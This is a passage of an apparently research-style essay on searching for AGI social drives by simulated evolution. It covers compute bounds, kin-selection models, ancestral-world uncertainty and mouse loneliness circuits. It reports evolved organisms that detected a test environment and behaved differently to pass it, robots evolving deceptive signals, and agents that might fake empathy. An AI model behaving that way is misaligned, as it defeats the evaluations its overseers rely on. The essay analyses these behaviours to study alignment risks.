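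Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. They also expect engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They write that nobody knows whether avoiding such waste would cut the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But a cut of 25 orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10¹⁶ FLOP, about enough to run one human brain for ten seconds, which is too little for a search whose agents have human-sized brains.

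The estimates may also be too low because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, even if evolution produces a civilisation on only one planet in a vast number. If Earth was lucky, a faithful re-run of evolution would usually fail, and the searchers would have to simulate many Earths. One estimate in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection includes up to six orders of magnitude of extra compute for this.

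### From one lifetime to a whole search

Someone who already has a brain-like learning algorithm and needs only a reward function can skip most of this. The compute needed then depends on how many lifetimes the search takes and how much compute each one uses. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from a human brain performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds (30 years), which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for one lifetime.

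The estimates in the following table are illustrative and exclude the compute needed to run the simulated world. For comparison, the largest published estimate for a real training run, as of September 2025, was about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. Developers have probably done larger training runs since then, and the searches would look smaller next to those.

| Search | Lifetimes | FLOP per lifetime | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Total if a human-scale lifetime costs 10²³ |
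| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-running evolution | All animals with neurons | Varies | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 10⁴¹ |
| Reward function only, 100 agents for 1,000 generations | 100,000 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ | 200 | 10²⁸ |
| A few coefficients in a reward function that people wrote | 200 | 10²⁴ | 2×10²⁶ | 0.4 | 2×10²⁵ |
| Reward function only, with a small learner | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 0.02 | 10²⁵ |

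Re-running evolution is infeasible. Searching for a whole reward function with human-scale learners is beyond any ordinary project, though a determined government might one day manage it. Cotra estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP cost about 10 million dollars in 2019, and computing has become cheaper since. At the 2019 price, the search with human-scale learners would cost a trillion dollars, the search with a small learner would cost 100 million, and tuning a few coefficients would cost 2 billion.

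The last column assumes that growing up takes a tenth as much computation, which is within the uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* cites Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over a 30-year life. The full reward search would take as much compute as 20 Grok 4 training runs at the low end of that range and 2,000 at the high end.

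Cotra thought that a lifetime's worth of training would take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied that by about 1,000, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts and partly because neural networks need so much data. Further adjustments raised her median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, and according to Epoch AI she gave the whole anchor a weight of 5%. With the factor of 1,000 alone, even the 200-lifetime search would take as much compute as 400 runs of Grok 4. Searches with human-scale learners are therefore feasible only if brain-like AGI needs much less compute than she estimated.

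Byrnes argues that a further penalty for clumsy engineering counts the same thing twice, because Carlsmith's figure already converts the activity of neurons into computer operations. He also argues that a machine that learns the way a brain does should need about as much data as a brain. He expects the right factor to be well below one, because a programmer who understands an algorithm doesn't have to simulate the cells that run it. He imagines a circuit of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round. Simulating the circuit requires a model of every neuron and connection, but one line of code that calculates a sine wave does the same job.

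His argument depends on people first working out the brain's learning algorithm and finding it simple enough to write down. He assumes this for the sake of the post and does not fully believe it. The assumption fits this case because a search for drives to put into a brain-like AGI needs a brain-like learner anyway. But his argument applies only after the algorithm has been optimized for a few years. The first working version would probably be much slower, and the first search might have to use it.

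### How much selection can learn in a generation

Selection also limits how complicated a reward function the search can find. Suppose that a search keeps a fraction $f$ of its population each generation and copies the survivors. To learn that a design is in the top half is to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question, or one bit of information. To learn that it is in the top quarter is worth two bits. In the simplest model, a generation of selection therefore supplies at most

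$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f} \text{ bits}$$

A search that keeps the better half of its candidates in each generation gains at most one bit of information per generation, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 generations. That is enough to set the fourteen weights in Wang and colleagues' reward network, which take 112 bits at eight bits per weight. At the same precision, a reward network with 100,000 weights takes 800,000 bits, so the search would need at least 800,000 generations. With 100 human-scale agents per generation, that comes to 8×10³¹ FLOP, or 160,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

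The same limit explains why running all 100,000 lifetimes at once can't shorten the search. Picking the best of 100,000 agents supplies only 17 bits, because each doubling of the population adds just one bit. Spread over 1,000 generations, the same lifetimes supply 1,000 bits if half the agents survive each generation, and up to 6,600 if only the best of each hundred does. But such strict selection leaves little variety to select from, because the whole population descends from one agent. The 200-lifetime search could run as ten rounds of 20 agents, keeping the best each time, which would supply at most 43 bits, enough to set five coefficients fairly precisely.

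Biologists face the same question about natural selection, and the answer depends on whether a species reproduces sexually. Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay, who in 2009 calculated upper bounds for both cases, using a model where each gene adds to fitness independently.

Sex helps a population keep improving under selection. For example, suppose each individual in a large population has 10,000 genes, each either right or wrong, and half of them start out right at random. The number of right genes then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the better half raises the average by about 40. Without sex, later rounds choose among fewer and fewer of the original designs, so the gains shrink. Sex mixes the parents' genes and restores much of the variation, so the population can keep gaining about 30 right genes a generation for many generations,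 even though each round of selection makes only one yes-or-no decision about each individual.

An evolutionary search can mix its survivors' reward functions in the same way, but the parts of a reward function rarely contribute independently. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with food and water, the best penalty for thirst depended on the rewards for eating, so combining two good reward functions could easily have produced a bad one. Random variation in the scores also keeps the real gain below the limit.

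However, the limit applies only to information about which agents survive. Meta-gradients also provide information about how to change every weight, and Eureka combined GPT-4's existing knowledge with a summary of each training run. A person who writes most of the reward function by hand supplies thousands of bits before the search begins.

### Small learners and large ones

The search in the table that needs the least compute saves a factor of 10,000 by using a learner that requires 10²⁰ FLOP per life. It could also finish in a reasonable time, since on hardware that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each life takes 28 hours and 1,000 generations take a little over three years. But the saving is useful only if drives found with the small learner still work in a large one.

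With 10²⁰ FLOP, an agent can live for 30 years with a ten-thousandth of a human brain's computing power, or for 28 hours with all of it. Neither option suits a search for human social drives. The smaller brain may never form the idea that another agent has an opinion of it, so a drive to be well thought of would have nothing to act on. The shorter life ends before reputation matters. A search can only select drives that make a difference to the agents it runs, so either way it would probably miss some of the drives that people care about most.

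The search may also find drives that, like the bird's taste for novelty, help only because the learner is limited. Generosity could be one. An agent that cannot foresee retaliation does better if it simply likes to share, so a search would select for that liking. A large learner can work out when others will retaliate and when they won't notice, so it doesn't need the drive for this purpose. If programmers installed the drive anyway, nobody would have tested how it competes with the learner's other rewards once the learner can plan that well. A more capable agent may also find ways to satisfy a drive that a weaker one could not. For example, an agent rewarded whenever others collect apples could learn to force them to work.

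Zheng and colleagues transferred a learned reward to a different learning algorithm, which is some evidence that rewards carry over between learners, but they tested only small agents. If small groups of hypothalamic cells control parenting in people as they do in mice, that is better evidence, because the same kind of drive works with brains of very different sizes. But natural selection kept adjusting those drives as brains grew, while a programmer who moves a reward function from a small learner to one 10,000 times larger skips the intermediate sizes.

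Shulman and Bostrom raise a related doubt about clever animals. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, but their brains may use algorithms that nobody could build up to human level, just as a chess program does not extend to other tasks. Good behaviour in a small agent could likewise depend on algorithms that can't be built up to human level.

Developers of large language models cannot afford to try many settings at full size, so they try them on smaller models and extrapolate. A search for drives could do the same, using learners trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP to see whether the best reward function changes steadily or abruptly with size. A steady trend would be encouraging, but it could still break at the size where agents begin to understand that someone is testing them.

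A direct check using ten lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, would take 10²⁵ FLOP, no more than the small search itself. But each lifetime would create an agent with roughly human abilities, and with drives that nobody had tested at that scale, so the programmers would need a way to keep it from doing harm before they knew whether the search had worked.

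## What the simulated world would have to get right

Even with unlimited compute, an outer-loop search could find only drives that raised the fitness score in its simulated world. Singh and colleagues' bird developed a drive to seek novelty because the worms in its world kept moving. Whether a search finds compassion likewise depends on how compassionate agents fare in the simulated world.

### Selecting for intelligence alone

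Scoring agents only on how well they solve problems may not produce the desired social drives, if Byrnes is right that intelligence does not require social instincts. A search for intelligence would tend to find curiosity, and perhaps also a drive to attend to people and speech, because an agent with only curiosity might spend its life finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. But Byrnes thinks a learner does not need compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness or a fear of spiders.

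Byrnes's main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can also be socially skilled. He thinks someone with a good model of people can get them to do what he wants, just as someone with a good model of a car engine can control the engine. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, but their social drives differ widely. If he is right, a search that scores only intelligence would rank an agent with compassion no higher than one without it, and which one survived would be a matter of chance.

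However, all these people grew up among others who fed them, talked to them and taught them. Their cases are evidence that one person can be intelligent without the usual drives, but not that a whole population could. If simulated agents had to raise their young and learn from their elders, a population without attachment might never build up knowledge worth passing on. A search for intelligence would then favour attachment, but only because the designers had put childhood and teaching into the world.

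The search might also produce an AI that only imitates empathy. Byrnes mentions classes that tried to teach psychopaths empathy but only made them better at faking it. If faking empathy works as well as feeling it in the simulated world, the two get the same score.

### Who meets whom

A small example makes it possible to work out exactly when concern for others evolves. Agents meet in pairs, and each can help the other. Helping costs the helper $c = 1$ and gives the partner $b = 3$. An agent's fitness is its own payoff, but it learns from a different reward:

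$$\text{reward} = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

The weight $w$ is inherited. Helping changes the agent's reward by $-1 + 3w$, whatever the partner does, so the agent learns to help if $w$ is above 1/3 and learns not to if $w$ is below 1/3. Two helpers who meet get 2 each, and two non-helpers get nothing. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper loses 1 and the non-helper gains 3.

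The designers must also decide who meets whom. Suppose that with probability $p$ an agent's partner has the same genotype, and therefore the same $w$. Otherwise the program draws the partner at random from the whole population, in which a fraction $x$ are helpers. A helper then meets another helper with probability $p + (1-p)x$, and a non-helper meets a helper with probability $(1-p)x$. Their average payoffs are:

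$$\text{helper: } \; b\,[\,p + (1-p)x\,] - c \qquad\qquad \text{non-helper: } \; b\,(1-p)x$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $pb - c$. The terms with $x$ cancel, so it makes no difference how common helpers already are. Helpers out-reproduce non-helpers only if

$$pb > c$$

which here means that $p$ must be above 1/3. If a tenth of the population are helpers and $p$ is 1/2, helpers average 0.65 and non-helpers 0.15, so helping spreads. If $p$ is 1/5, helpers average −0.16 and non-helpers 0.24, and helping dies out, even though everyone would be better off if all of them helped.

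Both $w$ and $p$ have to exceed $c/b$, because the weight $w$ determines what an agent learns to do and $p$ determines whether agents that do it leave more offspring.

The condition on $p$ is a version of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals sometimes help others to their own detriment. Under this rule, helping spreads when $rb > c$, where $r$ is the relatedness of the two animals. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (2021) defines $r$ as the probability that a gene copy taken from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient's genome. Full siblings have an $r$ of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. With the numbers in the example, evolution would favour helping a sibling but not a cousin.

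Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the credit or share it equally among the other seven. The researchers set $r$ by cloning: eight copies of one robot gave a relatedness of 1, and eight robots picked at random gave 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations. Altruism always evolved where $r$ was greater than $c/b$. The robots had no reward function and did not learn, since their 33 genes fixed their behaviour directly. The experiment therefore tests the condition on $p$ but not the step from drive to behaviour.

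Without relatives around, agents can evolve to avoid each other rather than just ignore each other. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots that always met clones of themselves evolved to help often. Robots that met random partners helped less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partners, which means they were avoiding them.

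Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, came closer to the worked example, because their agents inherited a weight on other agents' payoffs. The agents lived on a grid and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. An agent with "friendliness" $\rho$ gave a weight of $\rho$ to its neighbours' average payoff and $1 - \rho$ to its own. With the study's payoffs, an agent cooperated unconditionally if its friendliness was above about 0.48. Between 0.05 and 0.48, it cooperated only if enough of its neighbours had just done so.

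All the agents started out selfish, and selfishness persisted when offspring settled in random places. When offspring settled next to their parents, friendliness stayed rare for a while and then spread within a few generations, because one unconditional cooperator could set off a cascade among neighbours who were already willing to cooperate if others did. The agents could not recognize relatives, but when offspring stay close, friendly parents are surrounded by friendly children, which has much the same effect as a high $p$.

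In all these simulations, whether concern for others evolved depended on a line of code about partners or birthplaces. Wang and colleagues found the same in Cleanup and Harvest when they changed which agents played together. So when designers write the matching rule, they largely determine, perhaps without noticing, whether the search will produce agents that care about each other.

They also decide whether agents can tell relatives from strangers. If some agents in the example help only when paired with their own genotype, they don't lose $c$ by helping strangers. They therefore do better than unconditional helpers by $(1-p)c$, or 0.5 when $p$ is 1/2, and selection favours nepotism. Waibel and colleagues prevented this by making their robots look identical and giving them no memory of past encounters. An AGI could easily tell people from copies of itself, so a drive that evolved in a world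 with recognizable kin might not extend to people.

The tasks available in the simulated world also matter. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes robots that evolved to cooperate in pushing tokens when every token in the arena was too heavy for one robot. In an arena that also had small tokens, unrelated robots pushed the small ones, while related robots still cooperated on the large ones even though this left them individually worse off.

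Competition can even turn the weight negative. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023), a review of economists' work on inherited preferences, gives the example of two people fishing in one lake. If one puts in effort $x$ and the other $y$, the first gets $(10 - y/2)x - x^2$. Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose one is replaced by a spiteful fisher, whose reward is its own payoff minus half of the other's. The spiteful fisher chooses a higher effort, about 4.52. The selfish fisher can tell that the other is spiteful and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher then gets 16.02, slightly more than selfish fishers get from each other, so spite spreads. Alger's formula puts the stable weight in this game at −0.2, and when everyone has it, each gets only about 15.6.

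In games where one player's effort makes the other's more productive, selection favours a positive weight for the same reason, even between unrelated players. Both results assume that players can see each other's preferences. If they cannot, and partners are unrelated, selection favours plain selfishness. So how well the designers let agents read each other's motives could determine whether the search produces kindness, indifference or spite.

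### Many drives behind one behaviour

Suppose the designers set $p$ to 1/2 and the search fills the world with helpers. They still would not know which drive they had found, because every weight $w$ above 1/3 is equally fit. For example, an agent with a $w$ of 0.4 and one with a $w$ of 20 both help at every meeting, so they have the same fitness.

The difference would appear only in a new situation. If the helper lost 1 unit and the partner gained 2, the agent with a weight of 0.4 would stop helping. The agent with a weight of 20 would lose 1 unit to give its partner 0.1, so anyone could exploit it. The drive also need not involve the partner's welfare. An agent that gets 2 points for the act of helping, regardless of the result, also helps every time. Outside the simulation, it might force help on people who don't want it.

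When a trait doesn't affect fitness, selection doesn't determine its value. Among Waibel and colleagues' robots, sharing and keeping gave equal fitness when $r$ was exactly $c/b$. The level of altruism then drifted, and it varied more than ten times as much between populations as when selection favoured either sharing or keeping. Repeated searches for a drive could likewise end with very different weights above 1/3.

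The way mutations are coded can also affect the result. Grund and colleagues worried that unbiased mutations would artificially push friendliness towards 0.5, so they gave each mutation a four-in-five chance of setting the child's value below its parent's. Their populations ended with a broad spread of friendliness, whose shape was partly due to this choice and partly to natural selection.

The possibilities would narrow if the cost of helping varied from one meeting to the next. An agent with weight $w$ helps whenever $c/b$ is below $w$, but helping increases its fitness only when $c/b$ is below $p$. An agent with a weight below $p$ misses chances to increase its fitness, and one with a weight above $p$ sometimes helps when doing so reduces its fitness, so the fittest weight is $w = p$. Alger reports a matching result, that the stable weight equals the relatedness, for games in which neither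 player's effort changes what the other gains from their own effort. A search in such a world would give a definite answer, but the designers would have set that answer themselves by choosing $p$.

Even a varied world may not determine which kind of social drive the search produces. Alger compares an altruist, who gives weight to the other player's payoff, with what she and the economist Jörgen Weibull call *Homo moralis*, who gives weight to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. In one common game about contributing to a shared good, populations of the two types contribute the same amount, so neither can displace the other. In a stag hunt, where a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, the two types can behave differently.

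An AGI with the altruist's drive would be happier when people were doing well. One with the drive of *Homo moralis* would not react to their fortunes, since it would consider only how it would do itself if everyone acted the same way. A machine that doesn't eat would do fine if everyone paved over farmland, so it might see nothing wrong with doing that. Alger notes that experiments can tell the two motives apart in people. Designers could run similar tests on the agents that a search produces, but they would have to think of the situations in which the candidates behave differently, and they would get no hint from a search that never created those situations.

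### What is known about the ancestral world

If the aim is to recover human drives, the safest course would be to recreate the conditions that produced them. A faithful world might need all of the following, and leaving any of them out could cost the search a drive:

| Feature of the world | Drives that might depend on it |
| --- | --- |
| Kinship | Care for relatives |
| Long childhood | Attachment to parents, tenderness towards the young |
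| Repeated dealings | Gratitude, anger at partners who don't repay |
| Reputation | The wish to be well thought of, shame |
| Punishment | Guilt, willingness to pay to punish cheats |
| Group conflict | Loyalty to one's own group, hostility to others |
| Culture | Readiness to copy others and follow their norms |

The right-hand column is guesswork, because several of these features can produce the same behaviour. Grund and colleagues list earlier models that explain fairness by repeated dealings, costly punishment, reputation or favouritism towards relatives. If each can produce fairness in a simulation, we can't tell from people's fairness which of them produced it in human history.

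Archaeologists and anthropologists can supply some of the settings. *The economics of early inequality* (2023) reports broad agreement that almost all humans lived in small, mobile foraging bands 15,000 years ago. Bands of this kind today have a few dozen members, who share food and disapprove of anyone who tries to dominate. These habits make practical sense because the bands can't store much, everyone has access to weapons, and sharing protects each family against bad luck in hunting. Prehistoric bands faced similar conditions, so they were probably egalitarian too.

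Other researchers dispute how egalitarian prehistoric societies were. *Whither dominance?* (2024) notes that behaviour does not fossilize and cites Singh and Glowacki, who argue that recent prehistory contained many different kinds of society. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) mentions archaeological evidence of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* (2022) cites Wengrow and Graeber, who think that Upper Palaeolithic societies could be both hierarchical and egalitarian. A simulation in which everyone is equal would leave out any drives people evolved for dealing with chiefs.

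Most of the evidence comes from living hunter-gatherers, and *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* (2021) gives reasons for and against relying on it. The Agta resemble the Ache, the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi in camp size and in how closely campmates are related, although these peoples live on different continents, which is some reason to think past foragers lived the same way. But living foragers may be concentrated on land that farmers did not want, they have long dealt with neighbouring farmers and states, and studies of mobile groups overlook the settled foragers who had more inequality.

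Disputed details of camp life, such as how often families move, can greatly affect what a search produces. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022), living hunter-gatherer families often move between camps. In Grund and colleagues' model, friendliness failed to spread when offspring moved away from their parents. A simulation with realistic movement might therefore need something else, such as reputation, to sustain kindness. *Specialised minds* (2022) reports that foragers known for competence and generosity attract partners and support. It adds that the age of this way of life is uncertain, though parts of it may go back two million years.

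Researchers disagree even more about war. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) examines the view that human social drives evolved amid constant fighting between bands. Supporters of that view argue that chimpanzees attack outsiders and that the common ancestor of the apes was probably like them. They also argue that some recent foragers fought their neighbours and that people in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, probably did the same. Of these claims, only the one about chimpanzee violence is relatively uncontroversial. Including constant war in the simulation may produce agents that are loyal to their own group and merciless to others, while leaving it out may prevent both traits.

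### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees are a doubtful guide to the human past because bonobos are just as closely related to people and behave differently. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of other groups. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (2023) notes that nobody has reported such killings among bonobos, whose groups often meet peacefully. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* (2023) reports that males usually back each other in fights among chimpanzees, while females usually do so among bonobos. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025) describes female bonobos teaming up with females from other groups to attack males.

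One explanation is that bonobos domesticated themselves: natural selection made them less prone to lash out, much as breeders do with farm animals. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* (2023) gives two possible causes. Bonobos may have had less competition for food, or their ancestors may have had to work together after moving to a new place. If reduced competition for food was a cause, a modest change in the food supply helped to turn one ape's social life into another's. A simulation that got the distribution of food slightly wrong could then produce the drives of a different species.

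But the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos is not clear-cut. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) compared 9 groups of chimpanzees with 13 groups of bonobos and found no overall difference in how often they were aggressive. Bonobo groups were among both the most and the least aggressive. Tolerance at shared food also varied from group to group in both species. Much of the behaviour observers see may therefore come from local conditions and learning acting on the same innate drives. That would make a simulation harder to check, because designers would be comparing its agents' behaviour with that of real apes or people, and a match would not establish that the drives were the same.

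### Flaws in the simulator

The agents in a search adapt to the world as the code defines it, including the mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Solutions that scored nearly perfectly appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

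In another case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He put each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs. When he made the test inputs look like the normal ones, organisms evolved that used their speed-up tricks only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Selection alone was enough to defeat the test, since none of these organisms could plan.

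Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. In many of the cases, the researchers fixed the flaw and then got useful results, but they could fix it because the outcome was plainly absurd. A flaw in a simulated society might instead produce behaviour that looks kind. For example, if the designers gave agents no way to fake distress, the search could favour a drive to answer every cry for help, which would fail as soon as someone learned to fake one.

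Designers who do allow for deception may get more of it than they expected. Lehman and colleagues also describe small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could signal each other only with a blue light. Once some robots treated blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up next to the poison. In other runs, robots lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them.

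### Good drives instead of human ones

One could reply that AGI's builders want a machine that treats people well, and that it doesn't need the drives of a Pleistocene forager. A faithful world might even be a bad place to look for such a machine. If war and rivalry shaped human drives, that world would produce hostility to outsiders and jealousy along with compassion. Designers could instead build a world that never existed, with a high $p$, no war, and plenty of work that goes better when agents cooperate. They could also select directly for kindness. Such a world might take less compute to simulate, and disputes about the Pleistocene would no longer matter.

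This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the main attraction of human drives, their track record. Billions of people have lived with these drives, many of them in cities and states rather than foraging bands. Historians and psychologists know a lot about how such people turn out, including how badly they sometimes behave. A newly evolved drive would have no record outside the simulation that produced it. People also predict each other by imagining what they would feel themselves, which could mislead them about an AI with an invented drive.

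They would also lose an independent check on the search. Researchers looking for a human drive can compare the result, though imperfectly, with human brains and behaviour. Those who invent a drive can rely only on their own judgement of how the agents behaved, and in the helping example the agents behaved the same way for every weight above 1/3.

Human drives evolved among beings of roughly equal ability who could help, harm or outlive one another. An AGI might live among people who think far more slowly than it does and have little to offer it. No ancestral environment contained that relationship, so even a faithful simulation of one would not select drives for it. If designers want such drives, they will have to include beings in the simulated world that are weaker than the agents and unrelated to them, and make the agents' fitness depend on how those beings fare.

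## How neuroscience reads social drives from the hypothalamus and brainstem

Evolution has already built social drives into living brains, so reverse-engineering them does not require designing an ancestral world. Neuroscientists do most of this work in mice, where they can control a single type of cell, which is almost never possible in people.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint by Chen and Macosko that is not yet peer-reviewed, uses recent atlases of the mouse brain to explain why so many cell types are in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat much the same types of neuron many times, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Chen and Macosko compare these deep regions to tax software, in which every special case needs its own code. If they are right, understanding one circuit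 will help only a little with the next, and researchers will have to study thousands of cell types one by one. Byrnes inspired the preprint's central idea and helped with the writing, so it is not independent support for his view, but the cell counts come from atlases that several groups published in 2023.

### From a list of cells to a calculation

The work usually starts with a list of cell types. All of an animal's neurons have the same genes, but each uses only some of them. Researchers measure which genes each cell uses, across many thousands of cells, and software groups the cells with similar patterns. This identifies marker genes, which let researchers target one type of cell in later experiments, but it doesn't show what the cells do. The number of types depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide the cells. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive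 spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, sorted the same human cells into 52 types at one level of detail and 452 at a finer one.

To trace connections, researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons produce a fluorescent protein, which fills their long fibres and shows where they lead. A modified rabies virus shows which cells send signals to the chosen ones, because it travels backwards across a single synapse (a connection between two neurons) and then stops. Tracing shows that one group of cells can influence another, but not when it does so or how strongly. It also misses hormones and other chemicals that act at a distance.

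Researchers can also give neurons a protein that glows when they fire, and record the glow with a tiny microscope on the mouse's head while the animal moves freely. If a cell fires whenever a companion arrives, researchers can't tell from the recording alone whether the cell is detecting the companion, making the mouse approach, or responding to the companion's warmth.

Optogenetics can help separate these possibilities. Researchers give the cells a protein that makes them fire, or one that silences them, in response to light from an optical fibre. If the mouse seeks company when the cells fire and loses interest when they are silenced, the cells help cause the seeking. But the light makes many cells fire together, perhaps in a pattern that never occurs naturally. And if silencing the cells changes nothing, other cells may have taken over their role.

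The most useful version of this experiment for copying a reward function has two chambers, and the light stimulates the cells only while the mouse is in one of them. A mouse that keeps leaving that chamber finds the stimulation unpleasant, so the cells do more than trigger a movement.

Finally, researchers propose a calculation that fits all of these results. Usually more than one calculation fits, just as every weight above 1/3 produced the same helping behaviour in the simulated population. Neuroscientists have one advantage over the designers of that search, because the animal's internal signals give them evidence that they can't get from its behaviour alone.

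### The need for company in mice

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard used all of these methods to study loneliness. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept each one alone for up to five days, then reunited them in pairs for ten minutes. They used females because males often fight or mate after isolation. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent in contact, although isolation beyond five days had no further effect. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

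This pattern resembles hunger, which grows without food and fades during a meal. Isolated mice were no more anxious than other mice and showed no more interest in objects, so the pattern was not general restlessness. All six strains tested sought more contact after isolation, but the size of the increase varied widely. The researchers continued with FVB mice, which reacted most strongly, and C57 mice, which reacted moderately.

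Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small region near the front of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons, which they call isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet soon after her sister arrived, and became active again when the sister left. A separate group, the reunion neurons, did the opposite. Neither group responded in the same way to food, a pup, an unfamiliar female or being held up by the tail. Isolation neurons were more active in mice that later sought more contact, but reunion neuron activity did not vary with the amount of contact.

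After three days alone, FVB and C57 mice had about the same number of isolation neurons, but these neurons were more active in FVB mice. The two strains may therefore have the same circuit with different settings.

To control the isolation neurons, the researchers injected a drug while mice were alone. The drug activated an added gene only in neurons that were firing at the time, and the gene made those neurons sensitive to light. For the reunion neurons, the researchers injected the drug during reunions. Each main experiment used six to eleven mice.

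| Cells | Effect of making them fire | Effect of silencing them | Chamber where light makes them fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation neurons | Mice that live in a group seek more contact | Isolated mice seek less contact | Mice avoid it |
| Reunion neurons | Isolated mice seek less contact; mice that live in a group do not change | No increase in contact | Mice prefer it |

The evidence for the isolation neurons is strong, because activating and silencing them had opposite effects. The evidence for the reunion neurons is weaker. If they were the only signal that a mouse has had enough company, silencing them should have made reunited mice stay in contact longer, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of the neurons or that the brain has another way to register satisfaction.

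Tracing showed that reunion neurons form synapses directly on isolation neurons. About 80% of reunion neurons are inhibitory, meaning they quiet the cells they connect to. Reunion neurons also have dense connections to a midbrain area that releases dopamine, a chemical central to reward learning. The researchers measured a rise in dopamine in the striatum when mice of either strain reunited, though they tested only three FVB mice.

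The isolation neurons have several outputs with different effects. When the researchers stimulated only the branch leading to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, mice avoided the place where it happened but did not seek more contact or change how much they ate. Stimulating the branch to the arcuate nucleus, which controls appetite, made them eat less but did not make them avoid the place or seek more contact. The desire for contact seems to depend partly on a third target, which releases the hormone oxytocin. Blocking oxytocin receptors during isolation reduced the contact that mice sought afterwards. The circuit therefore has separate outputs for what looks like one feeling, and a programmer could copy some of them and leave out others, such as the one that reduces appetite.

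### How a mouse knows that it is alone

Liu and colleagues next tested which senses the circuit responds to. Vision seems to make little difference, because FVB mice are blind and a sighted version of the strain behaved the same way. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone, so sound and smell were not enough. Mice that could not detect pheromones through the usual organ also behaved normally.

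Touch was the remaining candidate. Mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company. After isolation, mice that lacked some of the sensory neurons for gentle touch sought less contact than normal mice did, but still more than if they had not been isolated.

The researchers then gave isolated FVB mice two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one bare. The mice preferred the soft one. They sought less contact with other mice after 30 runs through the soft tunnel, but not after 30 runs through the bare one. During recordings, the soft tunnel quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons, though these percentages come from only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons.

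In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, a researcher named Chang says it is "almost like you can override the system by providing sensory cues". This hardly matters for a mouse in nature, where almost anything soft and warm that brushes against it is another mouse. But a machine with the same drive might be just as satisfied by a substitute for company, and its designers would need to foresee that.

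### The finding as an input-output rule

Liu and colleagues describe their model in words and a diagram, but their main results also fit a short formula. Let $s_t$ be 1 when the mouse is in friendly contact at time $t$ and 0 when it is alone, and let $n_t$ be its need for company, between 0 and 1:

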